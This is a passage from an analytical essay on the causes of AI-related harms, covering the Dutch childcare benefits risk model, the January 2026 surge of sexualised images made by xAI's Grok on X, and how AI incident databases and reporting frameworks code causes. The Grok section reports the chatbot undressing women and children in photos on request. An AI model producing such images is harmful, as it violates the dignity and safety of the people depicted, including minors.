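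When the agency made its count, the government had recognised between 30,000 and 40,000 parents as victims. The model had selected 4,451 of them, or about 11 to 15 percent. Even if everyone in the group investigations was a victim, more than half of all victims were neither selected by the model nor included in those investigations. The agency applied the repayment rule to them after other checks, many of which it carried out years after paying the benefit. Full repayment demands had also begun before the model existed. Parliament knew by 2011 about the parents whom the junior minister tried to help in 2012.

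These shares are rough because the count leaves out 2013, for which records are incomplete, and because the two routes overlap. The agency passed risk scores to a team that helped start CAF investigations, although the group investigations began with suspicions about a childcare organisation rather than with the model. In the best-known case, officials visited 16 childminders and looked at eight parents' files before stopping benefits for a large number of families.

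The number of victims is also in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarised a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. If that is right, and all 4,451 were victims, the model's share could rise to roughly a quarter. The group that came through neither route would shrink, perhaps by a lot.

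However, the model did not necessarily cause the harm to the 4,451 victims. A study by the agency, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), sampled childcare checks that the model had triggered, with 100 cases for each of five outcomes. Where the check had stopped or lowered the benefit, 88 of 300 applicants (29 percent) were recognised victims. Where it had left the benefit unchanged or raised it, 58 of 200 were (also 29 percent). If these checks had been the main reason people became victims, the first share should have been much higher. The samples are small, and a check that changed nothing could still delay a payment, but in many of these cases the damage probably came from a different check or year.

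### What a perfectly accurate model would have done

Staff carried out 26,054 childcare checks after the model selected an application. In 16,336 of them, or 63 percent, they stopped or lowered the benefit. The other checks led to no change or to an increase. If the model had selected only applications that claimed too much, staff would have cut the benefit in all 26,054 checks, 59 percent more often. Parents with correct applications would have avoided an unnecessary check, but more parents with small errors would have been checked and told to repay the full amount.

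Under the all-or-nothing rule, a more accurate model could easily have done more harm if there were enough errors to find. There probably were, since one government proposal stated that the contracts or timesheets of most childminder centres contained inaccuracies.

A model that perfectly predicted whose benefits the agency stopped would partly be predicting who fails to answer a letter. The law required the agency to send a reminder and wait for a reply before stopping a benefit, but in 6,332 cases it stopped the childcare benefit of someone who had received a letter with questions and no reminder.

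Accurate selection would not have ended the discrimination either. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2024) reported that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on three individual cases in October 2023. The institute found the criteria for selecting parents neutral and justified, but it found indirect racial discrimination in how harshly the agency then corrected and reclaimed the benefit. Three cases cannot overturn the data protection authority's finding about the model, but they show that the repayment practice could discriminate on its own.

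Under a proportionate rule, the same predictions could have been useful. The model's official purposes included protecting applicants from mistakes. If an official had phoned the mother in the example, she would have owed €200 under that rule.

### Whether removing the model would have spared anyone

A defender of the focus on algorithms can reply that the model still chose particular people. Without it, a single mother on welfare who was checked in 2016 would probably have been left alone that year. This is largely right. Over six years the model selected 20,022 people, about 3 percent of the number of households that receive the benefit. If the agency had picked the same number at random, it would have picked very few of the same people.

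Others would have taken their place, because the agency had money for checks and a savings target to meet. But they would have been better off on average, so they would have had less to repay and might have been better able to fight back. Random checks would probably also have found fewer errors. The model may therefore have increased the total harm as well as directing it at poorer people. To estimate any increase, researchers would need to know how often randomly chosen applications contained errors.

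Without the model, though, the agency would probably not have chosen people to check at random. It already had a simpler scoring tool from late 2012, which used fixed rules and later inspired some of the model's indicators. It also checked people who claimed more than €20,000 a year. The 2024 study found 145 recognised victims among 500 of these high claimants and 146 among 500 people selected by the model. It found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly overall.

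This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers sampled equal numbers of cases for each outcome, so the study cannot show which method led to more cuts. From March to November 2019, the agency also used the model's scores to choose among the high claimants, so the model partly influenced the comparison group. Staff also flagged the model's selections for future automatic checks more often (233 of 600 cases, compared with 186 of 600).

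Geoffrey Rose's distinction between causes of cases and causes of incidence fits this evidence well. The model helped determine which parents the agency checked. The repayment rule did much more than the model to determine how many parents were seriously harmed, because it turned small errors into large debts regardless of how the agency found them.

### Fundamental causes

In 1995 the American sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan proposed a theory of why harm can persist after its mechanism has gone. They wanted to explain why poor people kept dying younger than rich people although the diseases that killed them changed. In the nineteenth century, dirty water and crowded housing explained much of the gap. Cities built sewers, but the gap survived, and smoking and diet came to explain more of it. Link and Phelan called low social status a *fundamental cause* of disease. Such a cause has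 four features:

- it affects many diseases
- it works through many risk factors
- it limits access to resources that help in almost any situation, such as money, knowledge, power and useful connections
- it keeps producing harm because new mechanisms replace old ones

If resources matter because people use them to avoid harm, they should matter less for diseases that nobody knows how to prevent. In 2004 Phelan, Link and colleagues found this pattern in American death records, where the gap in death rates between social groups was larger for more preventable causes.

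The benefits scandal clearly has the first three features. Parents with little money got the largest demands and had the least help in contesting them. The fourth feature is the one that matters for prevention. Comparing the years before and after a change could test it, but the agency last used the model in November 2019 and the government ended the all-or-nothing rule the following month, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

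The student grant checks by DUO, the Dutch education agency, seem at first to be a good example of replacement. DUO paid a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents and used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. The profile scored students on their age, their type of education and how close they lived to their parents, but not on their nationality. Journalists reported in 2023 that the students accused of fraud overwhelmingly had a migration background. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students.

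The DUO case is good evidence that deleting nationality from a model is not enough to prevent discrimination, but poor evidence that blocking one mechanism causes another to replace it. DUO began its checks in 2012, before the childcare model ran, and the two mechanisms operated side by side for years.

A lesser-known change at the benefits agency fits the theory better. In December 2019 the agency stopped using the model's scores to choose among high claimants. From May 2020 until December 2021 it considered whether a parent was in a programme to get back into work, because an internal analysis had found more errors among such parents. The agency had therefore adopted another criterion that tended to select people with few resources. But by then it could no longer demand a whole year's benefit for one small error, so a check should have cost these parents much less. The government had ended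 that repayment rule by decree about two months after the court changed its mind, while the parents were as poor as before, so the rule was easier to remove than a fundamental cause in Link and Phelan's sense.

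## Sexualised images made with Grok

The changes that ended the Dutch scandal came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. The same problem arises with Grok over a few days in January 2026. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. It has a public account on X, where users could ask it to alter a photo someone else had posted, and it would post the result publicly. From late December 2025, users used it on an enormous scale to undress women and children in photos, put them in swimwear or pose them sexually.

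Such requests had grown throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. They rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited the feature to paying users. Five or six days later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing.

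### How many images

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

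The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced a larger estimate. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images (65 percent) were sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

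The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the first figure by only about 30,000 in either direction (a 95 percent interval). The estimate for children rests on far fewer images, and its interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition is a bigger problem, because CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. It also did not look at the requests, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out, so the total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures that Grok made from text alone. Three million is therefore not the number of non-consensual images, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there were. However, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, describes all 3 million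 as non-consensual in its AI-written summary.

The researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). This is roughly in line with the other two estimates, which work out at about 8,300 and 11,400 an hour.

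### Capability, intent, access and distribution

Software that could make such images had existed for years. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would already undress women in public on X. The availability of these tools alone therefore does not explain what changed in January.

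It helps to treat the episode as one of Rothman's causal pies, with four component causes:

- *capability*: a model that can produce a realistic image of this kind
- *intent*: a person who wants one
- *access*: a way for that person to use the model, at a price and a level of effort they will accept
- *distribution*: a way for the image to reach other people

The first three are enough for someone to make an image that stays on their own computer, but publicly humiliating a woman underneath her own post also requires the fourth.

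Some users of the message board 4chan wanted such images but lacked easy access to the tools for making them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identified 16,876 requests on one 4chan board, about three quarters of them for pictures of people who were not celebrities. Requesters had to wait for somebody with the tools and the inclination to help. Only 22.6 percent of the requests received a matching reply, though some of the others may have succeeded in private. On X, users needed no volunteer, special software or new account. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the feature was free, with a daily limit.

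Access and distribution explain well why X could overtake every specialised site. They explain less well why this happened when it did, because Grok had already been making sexualised images in public for at least seven months. A huge audience learned about the feature from Musk's posts, and a change in its ease of use may also have contributed. Public posting probably then increased demand, since every image showed other users what Grok would do. If so, access and distribution partly created the intent. Many of the people who joined in might never have looked for a "nudification" site.

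### Interrupted time series

An *interrupted time series* can test whether a restriction worked. Researchers measure an outcome repeatedly before and after a change, and use the earlier measurements to predict what would have happened without it. The usual model is

*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dD*(*t* − *T*),

where *t* is the day, *T* is the day of the change, and *D* is 0 before that day and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the old level and trend. The coefficient *c* is the sudden change in level, and *d* is the change in trend.

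Suppose a site carries 100 abusive images on day 1 and 10 more each day, reaching 190 on day 10. A restriction starts on day 11, when the count is 80, and the count then falls by 5 a day. Under the old trend, the count on day 11 would have been 200, so *c* is −120. The daily change went from +10 to −5, so *d* is −15. By day 15 the site has 60 images instead of the predicted 240, a reduction of 180. Comparing only the average before (145) with the average after (70) would give a reduction of 75, half the true average reduction of 150.

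If the count had already been falling, the simple comparison would instead overstate the restriction's effect by including a decline that was already under way. This is a serious worry here because crazes fade and companies tend to act when the outcry is at its height.

### What the restrictions did

The published figures allow only a crude version of this analysis:

| Date | Event or measurement on X |
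|---|---|
| 22–30 December | 311,762 images of all kinds (Conger and colleagues) |
| 25 December–1 January | About half of sampled images show people in minimal attire (AI Forensics) |
| 31 December–8 January | More than 4.4 million images of all kinds (Conger and colleagues) |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users |
| 13–14 January | Under 10 percent of sampled images show people in minimal attire (AI Forensics) |
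| 14 or 15 January | X announces the block on putting real people into revealing clothing |

The surge is the clearest interruption. If the late-December rate had continued, about 93 percent of the 4.4 million images would not have appeared. This estimate is somewhat too high because requests were already rising.

Of the two restrictions, the paywall should mainly have reduced the number of images, while the filter should have reduced the share that were sexualised. Conger and colleagues reported that the paywall significantly reduced the number. AI Forensics found that verified users, roughly the paying ones, made 22 percent of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them after it. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody had newly subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78 percent.

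The share in minimal attire also fell by about four fifths, which suggests a filter, but AI Forensics took its second sample just before X announced one. X may have switched the filter on early, as AI Forensics suspected. Or perhaps paying customers made fewer such requests because X could identify them more easily. Sexualised images from Grok's account almost certainly fell a great deal, but two samples are too few to show a trend or how much each restriction contributed.

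Other events in those two weeks could also have discouraged users. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Musk threatened users who made illegal content on 3 January. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by the time Britain's regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation on 12 January. The most useful comparison would be daily counts from Grok's separate app and website, which the restrictions on X did not cover. If sexualised requests fell there too, the craze was probably fading, and if they rose, users were probably moving there from X.

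### Whether users moved elsewhere

After X introduced the paywall, people without a subscription could still generate images in the Grok app. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that they could also still edit images on X. In late January the app and website still produced sexual content in private, some of it much more explicit than anything Grok's account had posted. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) had already confirmed criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. This evidence does not show how many people switched from X to the app or website.

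The best evidence on displacement comes from the earlier closure of Mr. Deepfakes in 2025, shortly after an American law against publishing such images became almost certain to pass. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three other forums. It uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of subforums for other kinds of pornography, to predict how much activity the deepfake subforums would otherwise have had. Sharing and requests both rose above the predicted level.

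That result probably does not fully apply to X. Forum members had already sought out a specialised site, while many of Grok's users had joined a public craze. The other leading websites together produced about 79 such images an hour, according to TechSpot, against Grok's 6,700. Even if they had all grown tenfold, they would have replaced only about a tenth of Grok's output. This count omits images made for private use, but those at least do not appear in public replies where the victim's friends and colleagues can see them.

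### Remedies and the EU ban

Each remedy acts on a different component:

| Remedy | Component | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of action against users | Intent | Very many users to pursue |
| Filter on images of real people | Capability | Covered Grok's account on X, not the app or website |
| Paywall | Access | Paying users kept the feature, and the app stayed free |
| National blocks | Access | Two countries only |
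| Removal of posts | Distribution | 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on 15 January |
| EU ban | Capability and access | Excludes most images of adults in swimwear |

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the EU ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system to generate such material. Fines for large companies can reach €35 million or 7 percent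 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The second situation covers general chatbots such as Grok as well as dedicated apps. It makes a missing safeguard itself a breach, so people investigating similar incidents in future may find it easier to name the missing filter as a cause.

But the ban would have covered only part of what happened in January. The explanatory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity. Ordinary bikini pictures of adults therefore seem to fall outside the ban, though they were a large part of the scandal. X's own January rule is stricter on this point, and if X dropped it, the ban would probably still allow such pictures.

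National authorities are responsible for enforcement. The Brussels Times reported in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. Models that anyone can download are even harder to police. Köver explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) that a person who removes the safeguards from such a model becomes liable for the modified system, but the authorities must first find that person.

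### Who is responsible and what would have prevented it

Musk responded that anyone who made illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI's terms likewise make users responsible for what they generate. This is Hart and Honoré's choice principle, and it is right as a judgement about the users. A man who used Grok to undress a colleague in a photo chose to do so, and he isn't excused because it was free and easy.

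Even if users were responsible for the images, action against users was not necessarily the best way to prevent them. Responsibility depends on what people knew, intended and owed to others, which is a separate question from whether a change would have prevented the harm. AI Forensics traced its sample of 20,000 images to 8,500 users. Police and courts would have needed months or years to deal with even that many, whereas X could change the feature for everyone at once. After the Uber crash, the NTSB likewise named the operator first in its finding on cause but addressed its recommendations to organisations.

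The two questions overlap. Punishment deters some people, and it may be the only remedy that still applies when a determined abuser switches tools. Foreseeability also affects the company's responsibility. AI Forensics argued that xAI could not call the misuse unforeseeable, because users had not needed to circumvent anything, and the report from May 2025 supports this.

Still, being able to prevent a harm does not make someone responsible for it. The women could have prevented many of these images by never posting photos of themselves, and that passes the but-for test as well as the paywall does. Nobody should conclude that they were to blame or that the burden of prevention should fall on them.

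## What AI incident databases record

Researchers and officials who want to know how AI causes harm in general mostly turn to incident databases rather than long investigations of single incidents. A database can omit enabling conditions because they are absent from its sources or because it has no field for them. The entry on the Uber crash has both problems.

### How an incident becomes an entry

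The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, opened in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report of an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system. Editors review submissions and group reports about the same event under one incident number. Most reports are news articles.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, identifies AI incidents from news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then detects AI incidents among these groups. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) notes that the monitor uses only outlets the OECD considers reputable, based on how much traffic their websites get.

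The AI Incident Tracker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it now covers 1,600 incidents. Mylius (2025), who built the tracker, describes its two steps in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The model first summarises an incident and assigns its categories. It then rates the severity of each harm without seeing the original articles, because their commentary had led it to misclassify some incidents. Since the tracker takes its reports from the database, agreement between the two is not independent evidence of what happened.

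Journalists therefore decide most of what the databases record. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warned that the AI Incident Database overrepresents events that grab attention or fit current debates. Gradual harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, seldom produce an event to report. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of privacy and ethics incidents, found that developers and the organisations that use their systems rarely report incidents, though their reports could fill some of the gaps.

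Press coverage also makes trends hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* shows that the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Image and voice generators became much better and cheaper in those years, so part of the rise is probably real. But journalists may also have become more interested in deepfakes, and the two explanations can't be separated using the counts.

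### What the fields can hold

The tracker's causal classification has three fields:

- *Entity*: whether AI, a human or something else was the main cause
- *Intent*: whether the outcome was intentional, unintentional or unclear
- *Timing*: whether the risk arose before or after deployment, or at an unclear time

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) developed these fields for *The AI Risk Repository*, a collection of 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. They gave each risk exactly one value per field, which they acknowledged is a simplification because many risks arise from the interaction of human decisions and AI behaviour. They coded such cases, along with unclear ones, as "other", and this category contains 21 percent of the risks they coded.

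The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covers 988 incidents and lists AI as the main cause of 699, humans as the main cause of 281, and "other" for only 8. The last number is low partly because the page's definition of "other" does not mention interaction between humans and AI. Still, it is hard to believe that fewer than 1 percent of these incidents needed both a person and an AI system. None of the five cases examined so far could be attributed to a person or an AI system alone.

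A separate MIT classification sorts incidents by type of risk into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Two subdomains, "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics", describe enabling conditions. But the model has to pick a single subdomain for each incident, so it cannot label both an enabling condition and the mechanism.

The AI Incident Database also hosts a taxonomy called Goals, Methods, and Failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) explains that the taxonomy records what a system was for (such as face recognition), what technology it used and what technical fault made it fail. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", which is a sensible way to handle thin evidence. Because the causes it records are technical, the taxonomy is more useful to engineers than to regulators.

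The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, built a framework with 70 fields, mainly about the harm, who suffered it and where. The framework counts something as AI harm only if a "chain of harm" directly links the system's behaviour to the harm. This chain starts at deployment, so it excludes earlier decisions, such as choosing not to write a safety plan.

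Perset and colleagues proposed 29 criteria that countries could use for incident reports, seven of them mandatory. One of the mandatory criteria is how the AI system relates to the incident. A person filing a report can tick several options:

- the AI was the direct cause
- the AI was a "contributing factor"
- the AI missed a problem that it should have dealt with
- people relied on the AI too much or deliberately misused it
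- a developer, operator or user made a mistake ("human error")
- the AI worked as intended but broke the law
- "other", with an explanation

Accident investigators use "contributing factor" for any cause they list beside the main one, such as a company's poor safety culture. In the OECD framework, however, only the AI system itself can be a contributing factor, for example when traffic-management software worsens congestion during an emergency. Someone can therefore use this option to report that the AI played a secondary role without recording the main cause.

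None of the criteria concerns an organisation's management or a regulator's oversight, perhaps because of how Perset and colleagues chose them. They collected 88 candidates from four existing frameworks, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own monitor. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others for detail. The ten therefore could not include a question that these frameworks left out. Perset and colleagues did note that further guidelines might be needed to get information about causes from people with privileged access.

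### Incident 4

The Uber crash is number 4 in the AI Incident Database. Its one-sentence description says that an Uber vehicle in autonomous mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The *Incident 4* page also lists Uber as the developer and deployer and includes five machine-assigned MIT codes. The three causal codes are "AI", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment". The other two place the crash in the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations and its subdomain "Lack of capability or robustness".

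The NTSB named six factors in all, one probable cause and five contributing factors. The table shows where each could go.

| NTSB factor | Closest MIT subdomain | Closest OECD option |
|---|---|---|
| The operator did not watch the road | Overreliance and unsafe use | Human error |
| Uber assessed risks inadequately | Governance failure, at a stretch | Other |
| Uber oversaw its operators ineffectively | Governance failure, at a stretch | Other |
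| Uber did not deal with operators' complacency | Overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance |
| Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired | None | Other |
| Arizona oversaw testing insufficiently | Governance failure | Other |

The MIT subdomains include a good label for three of the six factors and a passable one for two more, but each entry can have only one subdomain. "Overreliance and unsafe use" would clearly cover two factors, and "governance failure" would cover one, or three if read loosely. The label the model assigned covers none of the six. An OECD report could record all six, because it allows several options and free text, but four of them would go under "other", where nobody could count them without reading every explanation.

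The model's choice is understandable, because the software did fail to recognise a pedestrian, and most people who read the early news stories would probably have picked the same label. But the NTSB took the software's failures as given, while the model focused on them and left out the safeguards. The two also disagree about the mechanism, since the NTSB put a human first and the model put AI first. The entry therefore omits both the background conditions and the cause that the official investigation ranked highest.

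"Post-deployment" is probably wrong here. Under the taxonomy's definition, deployment begins when end users, rather than just developers, use a product, and the car was a test vehicle with an Uber operator at the wheel. The same code appears on 958 of the 988 incidents. If the model treats any system that is out in the world as deployed, the field won't distinguish problems in testing from problems after deployment.

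Some of these gaps come from the sources. All 25 reports attached to the entry are from the press, and 22 date from 2018, before the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019. The first report in the list wrongly places Herzberg at a crosswalk. The articles do mention some conditions, however. The New York Times reported right after the crash that Arizona officials had attracted companies by promising light oversight. Readers can learn about the state's role from the linked articles, but it is missing from the codes that researchers download.

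### The entry rewritten as a death certificate

Medicine has a widely used form that records both mechanisms and conditions, the World Health Organization's model death certificate. In the first part, a doctor writes the immediate cause of death on the top line, then what led to it, and so on down to the underlying cause that started the chain. The doctor also estimates how long before death each condition began. The second part is for other conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain. If an elderly woman falls, breaks her hip and dies of pneumonia in hospital, her death normally appears in the statistics as due to a fall.

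Here is how Incident 4 might look on such a form. This is an illustration, and no database contains it.

| Part of the form | Entry | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Immediate cause | Car hit a pedestrian | Impact |
| 1b. Due to | Operator was looking down and did not brake | Seconds before |
| 1c. Due to | Operators worked alone on long shifts; Uber rarely checked their attention and had no adequate remedy for complacency | Months before |
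| 1d. Underlying cause | Uber assessed risks inadequately and replaced two operators with one | Autumn 2017 or earlier |
| 2. Other contributing conditions | Software misclassified the pedestrian and delayed braking; Volvo's own braking was off; Arizona required no safety plan; the pedestrian was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk | Seconds to years before |

All six NTSB factors and two technical failures fit. Each line has a fixed meaning, so a researcher could count immediate and underlying causes separately. For a country with many crashes like this one, inattentive operators would then rank first among immediate causes and poor risk assessment first among underlying causes.

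The first part of the form allows only one chain, but the crash required both an inattentive operator and a car that did not brake in time. Another analyst could put the software on line 1b and the operator in part 2. That chain might still end with Uber's risk assessment, because a better assessment could have caught the braking delay. The two analysts could therefore agree about the underlying cause even if they disagreed about the mechanism. A third analyst might stop at the operator's decision to watch television, which is where the causal chain would start under Hart and Honoré's choice principle.

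Writing something on the form's bottom line also doesn't prove that it caused anything. Doctors often make mistakes on real death certificates, even though they can examine the body and the medical history. An editor working from newspapers the day after the crash could have filled in little more than line 1a, so the form would be useful only if someone updated it after the investigation.

### What studies of many incidents find

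Hoffmann's study is the most careful attempt to find mechanisms across the AI Incident Database. She derived six from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated, then checked them on a random sample of 200. Three involve an intention to harm: systems designed for harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The rest are unintentional:

- *AI failures*: errors, malfunctions or biased output
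- *Failures of human oversight*: people who should catch a problem do not
- *Integration harm*: a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has put it

An incident could have several mechanisms. AI failures were the most common, occurring in 89 of the 200 incidents (about 45 percent). The margin of error from chance alone is about seven percentage points.

The case descriptions give more background than the counts. One describes NarxCare, which scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors are formally free to disagree with the score, but many states require them to consult the tool before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score, and some patients in severe pain go without medicine. Hoffmann accurately classified this as a failure of human oversight,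 but a reader who saw only that label might conclude that doctors need better training, when the pressure on them comes from the law.

Hoffmann also concluded that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". The study cannot establish this because it did not measure capability or count how many systems of each kind were in use without causing harm. It contains many examples of harm from simple, single-purpose systems, but such systems could dominate the database just because more of them have been in use, and for longer. The examples give good support to her narrower point that a weak system can do serious damage in the wrong setting.

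A newer study appears to reach the opposite result about technical failure. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Each incident got one primary failure:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or deployment context | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
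| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues recorded only the failure closest to the harm, so their study is weaker evidence than it looks that databases can capture enabling conditions. In one of their cases, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. They wrote that the severity came from the escalation procedure, which had no step for a person to confirm the alert, but they coded the case as a reliability failure, so the missing step does not appear in their totals.

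The large first group is also less about organisations than its name suggests. It includes 398 violations of "contextual norms", such as Snapchat's chatbot discussing unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. One could reasonably call some of these model failures. Counting all 398 as technical failures would raise that category to 45 percent and lower the first group to 29 percent. Of the other incidents in the group, 227 involve breaches of rules, 146 involve overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, and the remaining 8 cover everything else, including inadequate oversight.

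Two coders independently coded 150 of the incidents, and their agreement score for the type of failure was 0.67. A score of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues called these findings provisional. They also said their counts describe what gets reported and do not establish causes.

Technical failure accounts for 45 percent of incidents in one study and 15 percent in the other. The studies cover different incidents and define technical failure differently, and neither percentage is an attributable fraction. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* also found that organisational decisions and legal non-compliance were common causes. Researchers seem to find organisational causes in press reports fairly often, at least when they have a category for them.

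The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page shows almost no incidents of governance failure or competitive dynamics. These are two of the six subdomains of socioeconomic and environmental harms, and the page reports no more than three incidents a year in the whole domain, or at most 33 from 2015 to 2025. The AI Incident Database's page gives a similar limit, since its five largest domains contain 948 of the 988 incidents, leaving 40 for this domain and human-computer interaction together.

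A database that gives each incident only one label will rarely record weak governance or competition, however many harms they contribute to. Competition between companies, for example, almost never injures anyone directly. It may lead a company to release a product too early, but the database then labels the incident by what the product did.

Better classifiers would not solve this. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same 10 incidents from the same news reports, and the reviewers were told to ignore anything else they knew. On the causal fields, every model agreed with the reviewers' final answers more often than the two reviewers had initially agreed with each other. But the pilot tested only whether models classify news stories as people do, and on a very small sample. Two careful reviewers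 could both have coded the Uber crash as "AI" without seeing the NTSB's findings.

### Inferring the missing causes

When news stories leave out the background to an incident, a language model might be able to infer it. Mylius proposed this in *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents* (2024) and demonstrated a method in which a model infers possible causes from incident reports. Root cause analysis is a family of engineering methods that includes fault trees like the one Stanton and colleagues drew for the Uber crash. A model could draft a fault tree for every incident in a database within days, and researchers could then look for recurring conditions.

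The model may produce plausible causes whether or not there is evidence for them. Its training data includes many accident reports and accounts of companies cutting corners under pressure, so it could easily add "commercial pressure" to a crash where nobody has looked for any. Researchers who then counted the causes in the trees would partly be counting ones the model had added without evidence. Stanton and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they filled in the upper levels of an AcciMap from early news coverage. Mylius recommended the approach only with due regard for its shortcomings. It is probably best used to suggest questions for investigators, with every inferred cause marked as a guess until someone checks it.

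### How far the databases can defend themselves

The people who run these databases can fairly reply that they index events, and that an entry that leads a researcher to 25 articles is useful even if it doesn't summarise every argument in them. An editor who added organisational causes without evidence would also be accusing companies of negligence. Developers rarely publish what happened inside their organisations, so editors could write little about these causes in most entries.

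That defence works for most incidents but not for the Uber crash. The NTSB's findings have been public since 2019, but the entry's codes still reflect none of them. Only a small share of AI incidents are ever officially investigated, so adding the findings from those investigations would be manageable.

The other defence of the AI Incident Database is that it does not depend on one taxonomy. Its editors assume that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and according to its *List of taxonomies*, each contributor is responsible for their own taxonomy. Sidhu and colleagues agree that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because they answer different questions. Anyone who wants a taxonomy of enabling conditions could therefore contribute one.

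Applying it would be the harder part. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that CSET's annotators had classified 214 incidents by 2024, and Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy covered the full database in practice. Automated classification comes closest to full coverage, but it currently allows only one label per incident. The MIT team has suggested scoring the relevance of every category instead, so that the Uber crash could score highly for lack of robustness, overreliance and governance failure at once.

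A field for conditions would be useful even when editors had to leave it blank. If it distinguished "investigated and not found" from "nobody has investigated", researchers could at least count how often the background to an incident remains unknown.

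## What incident reporting laws ask about causes

Database editors can record only what journalists, companies or investigators have published, but governments can require a company to report an incident and explain it. How much information a reporting law yields about enabling conditions depends on which events a company must report and what it must say about their causes.

| Law | Trigger | Causal account | Deadline for first report |
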